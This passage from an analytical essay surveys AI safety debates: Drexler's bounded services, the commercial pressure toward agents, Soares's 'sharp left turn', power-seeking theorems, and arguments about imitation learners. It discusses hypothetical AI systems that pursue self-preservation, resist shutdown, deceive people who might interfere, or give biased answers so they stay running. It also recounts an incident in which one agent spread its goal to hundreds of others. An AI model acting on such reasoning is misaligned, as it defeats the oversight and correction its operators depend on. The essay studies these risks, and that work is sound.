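Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, replaced Karnofsky's single adviser with an economy of programs. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. He defines a service as delivering a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. His main example is translation, where the task ends once the program has translated the text it was given. A superhuman translator might draw on more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but it would use that knowledge only to translate the next sentence.

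No fixed list of services could cover every task, so Drexler's model includes services that develop new ones. Suppose a port wants to predict which containers of fruit will spoil, and no software exists for this. One service turns the request into a specification and asks the port about anything unclear. Another suggests designs, and others train a candidate, test it and monitor it in use. Each service stops when its job is done, and only the port has the long-term goal of losing less fruit. Given time, the collection could handle any task, so it has general ability although no single service does.

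The same process could speed up AI research. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, and the results will improve the services that do the research. Each advance would then help produce the next without any program rewriting its own code.

His main reasons for expecting this future come from ordinary engineering. Developers already separate learning from use. A maker of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet, train a new version centrally and test it before release. A translation app does not need the system that trained it. A stable product is also easier to test than one that keeps changing itself.

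Drexler also thinks that heavy optimisation makes a service safer. If developers reward a translator for quality and efficiency, any computation it uses to acquire resources or protect itself is waste, and training tends to remove it. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal, and Drexler points out that this includes goals that end within a minute. The instrumental argument for survival assumes a goal that extends into the future, so it lacks a premise when applied to a service with such a short goal. But this protection weakens as jobs get longer, because a service that runs the port's cold storage for a year would leave months of work undone if somebody switched it off in March.

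Finally, Drexler doubts there would be much demand for a self-modifying general agent, because the technology needed to build one would already supply services that do everything the agent could do.

### Where Drexler still expects agents

Drexler says people will still want systems that plan and act in the world, and that the theory of rational agents will describe some of them well. The development services he describes can build agents for particular tasks. He expects people to hand tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields to AI because they need speed. He thinks people will keep making strategic decisions, because good judgement matters more than speed there and because senior decision-makers like to keep their authority.

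He also expects the organisations that use these services to keep seeking money, influence and their own survival, as organisations do now. He leaves open whether evolutionary pressure could produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents, and asks for more research on it.

As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review* (2019), Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build a dangerous self-improving agent, but hopes that by then the world will have superhuman services for detecting and containing it. The researcher Wei Dai asked why there would be any such period of preparation, since once the services exist, somebody could connect a few of them into an agent straight away. Drexler's hope depends on this being hard, and his report gives more reasons to expect services to arrive first than to expect a long gap before agents follow.

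### Whether bounded parts make a bounded whole

Dai raised this in an exchange with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. In a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) had suggested splitting a long project between two bounded services, a plan maker that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor that carries out the next step. Shah thought this pair could do almost anything without developing subgoals such as self-preservation.

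Dai asked what would happen if the project's aim were to cure cancer. An hour is long enough to write a plan that includes deceiving anyone who might interfere, and the executor would carry it out. Shah agreed that his claim had been wrong. He now placed the dangerous subgoals "one level up", in the plan instead of in either service, and thought they would be easier to deal with there. This is an advantage because a person can read a written plan and reject it. But Dai had imagined a builder in a hurry, who drops the readable version and has the plan maker write directly for the executor.

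Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, found it plausible in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single system could do everything. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

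Ngo's own essay was an example of a task that doesn't divide easily. He had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while he wrote, and the writing kept changing that impression. It is hard to see how an "understanding" service would pass that changing impression to a "writing" service. A unified AI might well have internal parts, but training would shape them and people might not understand them. Ngo adds that if having parts were enough to make something a set of services, the human brain would qualify because it has lobes, so the label would not be reassuring.

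Ngo also asks who would combine the services for a new task. An overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to monitor a plan for months. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, but that reply again raises the question of whether services divided in this way can compete.

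Drexler thinks general ability can be divided among specialised services. He notes that people already achieve superhuman results through organisations whose members know different things. He argues that developers will get broad ability most reliably by combining focused skills. Shah accepts that this approach works sooner and needs less computing power. But in vision and language, networks trained on a whole task overtook systems that people had divided into stages, and he expects the same to happen to most services.

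### AlphaGo Zero, part by part

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, is a small working example of a system with a goal that its parts don't have. DeepMind (2017) started with a network that had no knowledge of Go and trained it only on games the program played against itself. The trained program beat an earlier version of AlphaGo, which had defeated a champion, by 100 games to 0.

The network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One, written p, is a probability for each possible move. The other, v, is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Ordinary search code uses these outputs to look ahead:

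1. From the current position, the code follows a line of moves, favouring those with a high p and those that have led to good positions so far.
2. When it reaches a position it hasn't examined, it runs the network there.
3. It passes the new v back along the line and updates the average score of each move, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
4. After many rounds, it chooses a move according to how often it explored each one.

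The share of exploration that each move received is written π, and the final result of the game is z. Training then changes the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss, which Silver et al. (2017) also use for the program's successor, AlphaZero:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. If the network forecasts 0.6 and the player wins, the term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The second term measures the mismatch between the network's move probabilities and the search. Suppose the search spent 70%, 20% and 10% of its effort on three moves, and the network had given them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The term is then about 0.89, and it falls to its minimum of about 0.80 when the network matches the search exactly. The last term only keeps the weights small.

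The formula has no term for choosing winning moves. If the search had favoured a terrible move, training would have taught the network to predict that move. Yet the complete program plays to win, and does so extremely well. DeepMind reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the network with search, and 3,055 for the network alone, playing whichever move had the highest p. At that gap, the network alone should win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program.

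The most obvious place to locate the goal is the search code, which steers towards positions with a high v. If a programmer reversed that preference, the same network would help the program lose. This fits the idea that a predictor has no purpose of its own and can be used for any purpose.

But the network's own rating is only slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Training had copied the results of many searches into the weights, so the network could reach winning positions from many starting points without any search code. By the outward definition, some of the goal-directed behaviour had moved into the predictor. The rating can't be used to determine whether such a network also plans internally.

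The source of the training targets, or correct answers, also matters. A weather network's targets come from the atmosphere, which the forecast does not affect. AlphaGo Zero's targets came from its own searches and the results of its own games, so better play changed what it learned next. Each adjustment of the weights reduced an error, but the process as a whole was reinforcement learning. A developer who says that every module only reduces error has therefore left out whether the modules' own actions helped produce the targets they learned from.

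### The pressure to let software act

Even if people can build tools and bounded services, they may still switch to agents. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and learn better.

The argument about usefulness starts from Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose a trading decision takes ten seconds, five for the software and five for a person to approve it. Even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. Once the software takes a tenth of a second, the person accounts for 98% of the delay, and a rival firm that skips human approval can make dozens of trades in the same time. Gwern adds that people want results more than advice. For example, a driver who asks for directions wants to arrive and would rather not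 drive at all.

Human checking can also stop improving results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

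This is a problem for Drexler's expectation that people would keep strategic decisions because quality matters more than speed. Ngo gives the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company has little reason to keep paying for the executive's approval, and may end up with one system that has an open-ended instruction to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and takes it more seriously than other threats. But unlike chess, most companies and governments have no agreed way of deciding what counts as winning, so even with better predictions, people still have to choose between profit, safety and fairness.

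Yudkowsky made a related point against Karnofsky, that most software already acts without human approval. A computer moves data around its memory without a user's permission, and a car applies stability control in a skid without waiting for the driver to agree. These examples show how natural it is to remove the human, and also that software with a small enough job can act on the world for decades without developing any interest in its own survival.

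Gwern's argument about learning is broader but less conclusive. A learner that chooses its own data can often learn faster. In a medical trial, for instance, researchers can stop early or put more patients into the comparisons that remain uncertain. Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

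Many of Gwern's examples of "actions" take place inside a computation. A network with an attention mechanism gives more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Choosing which part of a photograph to process is useful, but it doesn't require a goal that lasts after the photograph is processed. In Drexler's model, the development software could select the training data while the finished product stays fixed. So the learning argument shows that choice is valuable somewhere in the process, but not that the deployed system must be an agent. The commercial argument is stronger, and recent products support it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it.

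### How the forecast has fared

In 2019 Alexander wrote that there was no reason to build one AI that both translated languages and played Go. He suggested that asking an election-campaign service to design a rocket would be like asking Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. This part of the case looks weaker now, because a single language model translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions, and developers run the same model as an agent by placing it in a scaffold. Drexler has since acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models made general agents easier to achieve than he had thought.

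Shah's and Ngo's predictions have been more accurate. A single network trained on a huge range of text learned skills that developers would once have divided among many programs, and competition has pushed companies to let it act. But one of Drexler's points also has support, because a model trained only to predict the next word can have very broad knowledge without pursuing anything in particular. Some researchers now hope to keep powerful predictors in that state, even inside a scaffold.

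Drexler's emphasis on systems with many parts has also held up. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that compound systems have become dominant and that coordinating their parts is now central. Some companies are still pursuing smaller models. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the start-up Noeri as wanting "many small, specialized intelligences" and reports its claim that a small model directing others can outperform the leading models. Noeri is describing its own product, but the directing model it promotes as an advantage is close to Ngo's overseer.

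The components of today's AI systems are often agents themselves, which changes the safety argument. In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a "patchwork" hypothesis that general ability will first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. The idea resembles Drexler's, but their conclusion is less reassuring. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do, so they propose controlled markets in which agents deal with one another under rules, with audits and reputation records.

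The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows why the connections matter. In the port example, the lasting aim belongs to the people who ordered the work. At Hugging Face, by Levine's account, one AI agent supplied the aim and hundreds of others took it up. But the parts of this system were already agents, able to take an instruction and work towards it. The incident is good evidence that goals can spread through a group of agents, but very weak evidence that connecting a translator, a forecaster and an image classifier would produce a goal.

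It also tests one advantage Drexler claims for divided systems, that people can watch what passes between the parts. Investigators could study the break-in because the agents had written out their reasoning in ordinary language. Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. People might then be able to read the messages between agents but not the reasoning behind them.

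If competition favours agents, keeping AI tool-like will probably take more than good engineering. LessWrong's *Tool AI* lists a 2023 argument by Yoshua Bengio for building tools and banning "executive AI". In a more detailed 2025 proposal, *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, and would enforce this with legal limits on computing power and strict liability for developers.

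This responds to Gwern's commercial argument, because a law can restrain every competitor at once and a single cautious company can't. Autonomy is the hardest of the three to regulate, because a developer can add it after training. A general model that only answers questions would count as a tool, but adding a simple scaffold would make it an agent. Regulators would therefore have to examine the model, the finished system and the ways users can extend it.

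## The objection that general ability brings agency with it

Aguirre's proposal treats autonomy as something developers can leave out of a very capable system. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this because they think whatever makes a system good at hard, unfamiliar problems also makes it an agent, whether or not its developers intend it.

### Wanting as getting past obstacles

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that two observations about the AI of the time are more or less the same fact. The AI was poor at long projects, such as a large engineering job of a new kind or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing. It also showed little sign of wanting anything, which some people found reassuring.

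He uses "wanting" to mean goal-directed behaviour by the outward definition, and makes no claim about feelings or inner workings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long projects in the real world repeatedly run into problems. Soares gives the example of biological research in an earlier comment, quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the essay. Each result changes which experiment is worth doing next, so a plan that covered every possible result in advance would be impossibly large. A system that switched to a new target after every setback would rarely finish anything, so one that completes such projects has to notice each problem, find a way past it and return to the same target. Soares admits that this is close to a tautology.

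His second claim is more worrying, and he says he offers even less argument for it. He claims that the target the system keeps returning to may not be the one its developers trained it on. If they discover this only when the system is already excellent at getting round obstacles, and they try to switch it off, it will treat them as another obstacle.

Today's agents work on a single task for hours and are goal-directed by the outward definition while they do so. This fits the first claim but doesn't settle the second, because an agent can work steadily towards the target its user gave it and then stop.

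### Why restraints might give way

Developers could try to train such a system to accept shutdown. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that this training would fail when it mattered most. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It tries to teach them to accept shutdown by training them to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to limit their side effects by training them not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. It also trains them on moral dilemmas, which they answer well.

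Soares describes a "sharp left turn", in which one system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for good rocket engineers. He expects the system's abilities to carry over to the new subjects but its restraints to fail.

His reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as adding up apples and coins both teach arithmetic. He compares general ability to a well that many systems will slide into, whatever their goals. Nothing similar pulls those goals towards what the developers want. The restraints also get in the way of a system's goals, so a cleverer system has more reason to get round them.

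This last step assumes that the system is already trying to achieve something. If it has no aims, a restraint can't conflict with them, so the argument explains how a dangerous agent might escape control but not how a predictor would become an agent.

The argument is also hard to test. Soares says that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against his argument, and he concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than ability. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much autonomy and supervision each side expects AI systems to have.

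### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome). *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, explains why they expect the two to develop differently as systems improve.

Prediction has an objective standard, provided the scoring rule is right. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to what happened. Answering 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while answering 100% scores 0.70, so this rule teaches overconfidence. Using the logarithm of that probability, as language-model training does, fixes the problem. The average penalty is then 0.88 bits for answering 70% and 1.10 bits for answering 90%, and answering 100% brings an infinite penalty whenever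 it stays dry. The best answer under this rule is the true probability, so two excellent forecasters with the same information will give nearly the same forecast.

Steering has no such standard. Two excellent generals may fight on opposite sides, since skill doesn't determine which side a general is on. More data and computing power won't correct a bad goal, though they will tend to correct a bad forecast.

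Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction itself requires steering towards goals, even though pure predictors might seem to have no goal to get wrong. To predict how an unfamiliar physical system will behave, a scientist may have to design an experiment, start building the apparatus, and revise the plan after finding that it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next takes a little steering. On this view, training that repeatedly rewards success will also strengthen whatever steering the success depended on.

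The magnet example shows that gathering new evidence takes action. But a network that receives a question and returns a number doesn't build apparatus, and people can run the experiments for it. The point about choosing what to think also applies to such a network, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because a system can organise its reasoning without any aim beyond answering the current question.

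### The analogy with human evolution

Both authors rely heavily on human evolution, the one known case in which a simple selection rule produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but humans want good food, sex and the admiration of their friends, and they invented contraception so they could have sex without reproducing.

Another page on the If Anyone Builds It website, about why an AI's aims might differ from its training target, gives the example of sperm and egg banks, which offer people a chance to have hundreds of children. Few people are keen to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran a light-hearted online poll, which offered to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into a million children for a dollar. That is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 children, but roughly 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky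 and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, because the sample was not representative and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

They apply the same idea to an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring red barns, bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Each of these preferences produces a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

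The analogy works well as a proof of possibility. Natural selection made no reference to goals, yet it produced creatures with goals, and those goals differ from what it selected for. This answers the argument that a trained system can't have aims simply because nobody put them there.

This argument is much weaker as a forecast about error-reduction training. Natural selection acted on the consequences of behaviour, since an animal left descendants only if it found food and a mate. Reinforcement learning also acts on consequences. In error-reduction training, however, the correct answer is fixed before the system responds, and the response's only consequence is a correction. Natural selection also shaped brains indirectly, through the genes that built them, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly after each batch of examples.

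Soares mentions other replies he has heard, such as that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, or that culture gave humans their advantage. He accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee problems and adjust the training. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, is harsher in a 2024 memo on the website TurnTrout, complaining that many classic arguments about AI risk are vague analogies and intuitions about evolution. Turner argues that calling two processes by the same name doesn't show that one will produce the results of the other.

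### Three links in the argument

The objection depends on three steps to get from a narrow predictor to a system that resists shutdown: narrow skill must lead to general skill, general skill to planning, and planning to lasting goals that favour survival.

The link from narrow to general skill holds when training is broad. Language models, for example, learned to translate, summarise and write code from one large body of text. But the link has little support when training stays narrow. AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human at Go and learned nothing else. Soares's well also concerns systems that learn from many kinds of task. This step of the argument therefore doesn't apply if developers keep a system's task and data narrow, but they then give up the general ability that makes AI so valuable, unless they can assemble it from narrow parts.

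The link from general skill to planning has better evidence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple artificial tests of qualities that its authors think long tasks require, such as persistence and adaptability. Agents' scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 (out of a maximum of 1) with their scores on SWE-bench, a harder test of software work. This fits Soares's picture, but the authors call the results preliminary, and a correlation this high could also arise if some models are better at everything.

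Being able to plan is different from having goals of one's own. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader pointed out that a system could be very good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X, and could answer the same question about Y equally well. If people asked it again after every setback, it could guide a long project to completion, and they could change the goal by changing the question. Another reader replied that the model and its scaffold together would then want something, even if the model alone did not. Both are right, the first about the model and the second about the combined system, so this link in the argument does not establish that the network itself has the goal.

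A third exchange shows how hard it is to settle the matter by experiment. One reader gave a 70% chance that, by December 2025, AI could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookshop. The same reader expected that AI could do such long tasks without general goals that carried over between situations. A critic replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about whether a system is a tool, and that nobody had worked out how to measure this.

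The link from planning to lasting goals is the weakest of the three. Nobody has shown that a system able to plan will have a lasting goal, though a planner that already has one usually has some reason to stay switched on. People form and drop many goals without protecting them. One reader compared such goals to a pie business in an ideal economy, which opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, because survival isn't one of its goals.

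Maier, Maier and David (2025) explain in *Take Goodhart Seriously* why the results of training rarely match its objective exactly. The network can't represent every possible solution, the data are limited, and training stops before it reaches the best answer. For example, a network that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs may fail on an unusual background because it has learned to associate insects with leaves. This is a good reason to expect that a system's aims, if it has any, will differ from those its developers intended. But it isn't a reason to expect the system to have aims, since the insect classifier shows the same mismatch and does nothing to obtain the leaves it relies on.

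Another argument for expecting dangerous goals relies on counting. Few sets of goals would make a system behave well for the right reasons, the argument goes, but a huge variety of hidden goals would make it behave well during training to gain power later, so training will probably produce a hidden goal. Turner's memo gives a counterexample, a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of possible rules that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and the share that get even half of the remaining sums right is too small to compute with standard tools. By the counting argument, the network should have failed on new sums, but it learned to add.

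As Turner says, this doesn't rule out hidden goals. It shows that training strongly favours some solutions, so we can't predict much about which one will appear by counting the possibilities. Turner's argument also doesn't cover systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and the memo lists agents with large-scale instructions among its author's real worries.

Even a lasting goal needn't lead a system to resist shutdown. A reviewer of Soares's essay argued, much as Thorstad did, that a competing desire, such as acting with integrity, could outweigh that goal. Developers might also design the desire to finish a project so that it never makes betrayal look attractive in new situations, or rely on question-answering systems with people in the loop. The reviewer thought all three approaches faced many challenges, but Soares's essay rules out none of them.

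### What the theorems about power prove

Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about systems that already have goals. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.

Rohin Shah has objected that, without further limits, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact history of its twitches and 0 to every other history. So the claim that an advanced AI will maximise some utility function predicts nothing without restrictions on what the function can depend on. Restricting it to how the world ends up would exclude most twitching, but it would also assume much of the goal-directedness that the argument is meant to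 prove.

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start with an agent that collects reward according to the states it visits. Suppose the agent must end up in one of four states and stay there. It is switched off in one state and running in a different room in each of the other three. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. The switched-off state has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown.

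The paper uses "most" in this sense when it says that most reward functions favour staying on. Its general theorem compares two sets of options, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown usually offers only one option, so reward functions tend to favour staying on. By the same reasoning, optimal play in Pac-Man avoids the ghosts under most reward functions, even ones unlike the game's usual score.

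The proof requires a finite number of states, an agent that can see the whole state of its environment, and perfectly optimal behaviour. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirements of full visibility and optimal behaviour. Their version needs only a decision process that can be aimed at different outcomes by changing some setting, such as its reward function.

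Thorstad makes two objections to the method itself. Suppose engineers replace the switched-off state with a large "Dreamland", which the agent can never leave but where it can move freely among a thousand states, all harmless activities such as counting sheep. The theorem now implies that the agent would tend to choose Dreamland, so engineers could apparently solve the problem by adding harmless states. Someone might reply that a clever agent would see all those states as much the same. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

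The other objection is that the theorem relies on rearranging an agent's values but doesn't model the training that produces them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become one. Turner now largely agrees, and in the 2024 memo calls both papers "irrelevant counting arguments". In another post on TurnTrout, Turner still regards the second paper's results as informative about the default incentives of systems that make decisions because they care about some outcome.

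In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea. Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are unknown. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures power by the range of outcomes the agent can bring about.

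If an agent could get the same result by staying on and doing nothing as by being switched off, then staying on gives it every option that shutdown does, and more. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the larger range of options. If that range extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and accept at least a small risk to get it.

Many real choices don't fit this pattern, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is five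 in six. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. Nobody can say which position is more powerful, or which one an unknown agent would choose, without knowing more about its goals.

Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is real but may often fail to predict what agents will do. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining almost total control, because such control would serve nearly any goal. It is much less useful for predicting what agents will do in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they may want.

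The conclusion also depends on the agent being a maximiser. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* treats utility maximisation as one kind of goal-directedness, and one that easily leads to conflict over resources. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes until there was too little energy for both projects. A system with more limited goals might never run into that shortage.

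These results all concern the last step of the objection, from having a goal to valuing survival. They begin with an agent that has preferences about outcomes, so they can't show that training a system to reduce error produces such an agent. Tarsney thinks it is far from obvious that a system with enough cognitive ability must be an agent, but expects people to build agents anyway.

### A system that only gives probabilities

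A hypothetical network has been trained on most of what people have written. It encodes more knowledge of medicine, law and physics than any person has, but its only answer to any question is a probability. It has no tools and no memory between questions.

By Soares's argument about long projects, this network's behaviour should show no wanting, because the network never meets an obstacle or has to turn back towards a target. So no matter how general its knowledge is, that knowledge doesn't make it goal-directed by the outward definition. The claim that general ability brings agency is plausible only if "ability" means completing difficult projects, and this network doesn't complete any.

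That could change if a short program repeatedly queried the network for various actions' chances of success and carried out the action most likely to succeed. Soares's argument would then apply to the combined system. But the goal would come from the program's queries, and deleting the program would remove the goal.

If prediction requires steering, researchers could also look for that steering inside the network. Some questions need only recall, such as how often a common drug causes a rash, while others need original reasoning, such as whether a new kind of reactor will work. A network that predicts accurately enough on the harder questions should contain machinery that chooses which lines of thought to follow. This machinery would not be alarming by itself, because it might serve only to answer the current question and have nothing left to do afterward.

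The objection implies danger only if the network also has an aim that persists after it answers a question. Even then, most of its answers could be accurate, and bias would appear where a false answer served the aim. Suppose somebody asks how likely the operators are to regret leaving the network switched on for another year. The best estimate is 60%, but the network answers 30% because it can serve its aim only while running. If training included many such questions with known outcomes, this bias would raise the average surprise on them by about 0.28 bits, so training would push against it. Training would not push directly against bias on questions that nobody ever scores.

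The objection leaves room for biased answers on unscored questions, but it doesn't show that they are likely. It also doesn't predict the direction of the bias, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat the destination as a free parameter. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader doubted that such aims would develop at all, since a predictor can't change its training data to suit its future goals, but allowed for an exception if its answers led people to change the world. Another reader was more concerned, arguing that a system that can design a working fusion plant must anticipate obstacles about as well as an agent that builds one, so the thinking inside the two might be much the same, whatever form the answers take.

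## The case that imitation learners stay safe as they improve

An imitation learner predicts what a person would write or do next. A scaffold can carry out the predicted actions, which makes the system much more useful than a network that only gives probabilities. Michael Cohen, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter, of Google DeepMind, think such a system would very probably not cause human extinction, however much it improved.

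### A takeover as a failed imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a machine that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. Training changes the network's weights whenever its predictions differ from what people actually did, so better training should make a takeover less likely. They argue that anyone who predicts the opposite has to justify every step of their explanation.

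"Safe" here means only that the imitator's behaviour does not go far beyond anything people do. People lie, steal and plead for their lives, so an accurate imitator might do all of these, and might argue against its own shutdown.

Grilo (2024) posted a draft of the paper on an online forum, where one reader objected that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to. There are no data on what people would do with that ability. Another participant replied that most people stop taking risks for money once they have plenty, but the first reader said they would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted $10 trillion without other people's consent.

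This objection weakens the first observation more than the second, since even a tyrant usually wants some people alive. It also shows how much the argument depends on the imitator's ability. An imitator about as capable as one person couldn't take over the world, and one capable enough to do so would be in a situation that no human example covers. A commenter on Cohen's earlier post *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that humans and imitations of them may not be safe in extreme circumstances. A thousand fast copies of one person would be in such circumstances from the start.

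Real imitators are also imperfect. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that when a system can't match its target exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates the target. Training reduces the average error but doesn't determine which errors remain. Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut describe one particularly bad error, in which a subroutine inside the network takes control of its outputs.

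### Goals for deciding what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument that very good prediction requires steering, writing that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. If a subroutine chooses what the network pays attention to so that it predicts accurately, it might do even better with all the world's computers, so a clever enough subroutine would try to take control of them.

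Their quick answer resembles Drexler's point about bounded services, since making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main answer concerns what the subroutine could learn about the effects of its own choices. Suppose it is helping to predict the next word of an email and can direct effort to either the sentence's grammar or the writer's mood. To choose well, it needs some model of each option's effects.

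Two models of what the subroutine's choices do fit everything it has experienced so far. In "Model N", a choice changes the computation, the computation produces a prediction, and nothing after that matters. In "Model M", a choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth and may affect the world around it. Cohen and Hutter think the subroutine would use Model N because it is much simpler. Engineers build computers so that a calculation affects the outside world only through its output. An unusual calculation might disturb the hardware and affect the world in another way, but until that happens, the subroutine has no evidence of it.

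Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs something extra, even if a good predictor of humans already has a lot of information about Earth, including its computers. A description of Earth, they say, covers only what the computer actually does. To compare options, the subroutine also needs information about what would follow from the options not chosen. Model M therefore needs rules that connect every possible choice to the state of one particular machine, and physics doesn't supply those rules.

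This is a good reason to doubt that a short-lived subroutine would plan a takeover. But it assumes that training favours the simpler model, which Cohen and Hutter argue for but don't test. The argument also works best when the computation is isolated. If a system's outputs change the text it later trains on, its choices have effects that Model N leaves out.

### The planner inside a simulated person

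In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a network that can simulate a human working out how to achieve something must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter grant this but dispute the next step, that the planning subroutine would discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its goals.

Proponents point out that people plan fairly well but a bit lazily. A network that predicts people needs to reproduce that kind of planning, and a planner that would use every resource in reach would not help it predict them.

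They also argue that a planner can't do anything without a goal, a list of available actions and some account of what those actions do. Suppose the network is simulating a manager who wants computers manufactured and can send emails and use a bank account. The planner works out the right keystrokes, but nothing inside the network sends the emails, so no computers are made. To affect the world directly, the planner would have to treat its own machine's memory as the thing it can act on, and simulating a manager never requires that.

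This second reply doesn't cover a network in a scaffold, because the scaffold does send the emails. The plan then takes effect, but it is still the manager's plan, about as clever and honest as the manager, so the point about human planning holds. Safety then depends on whom the system imitates and what it has access to. For example, an accurate imitation of a fraudster with access to a bank account would commit fraud.

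### Learned optimisers

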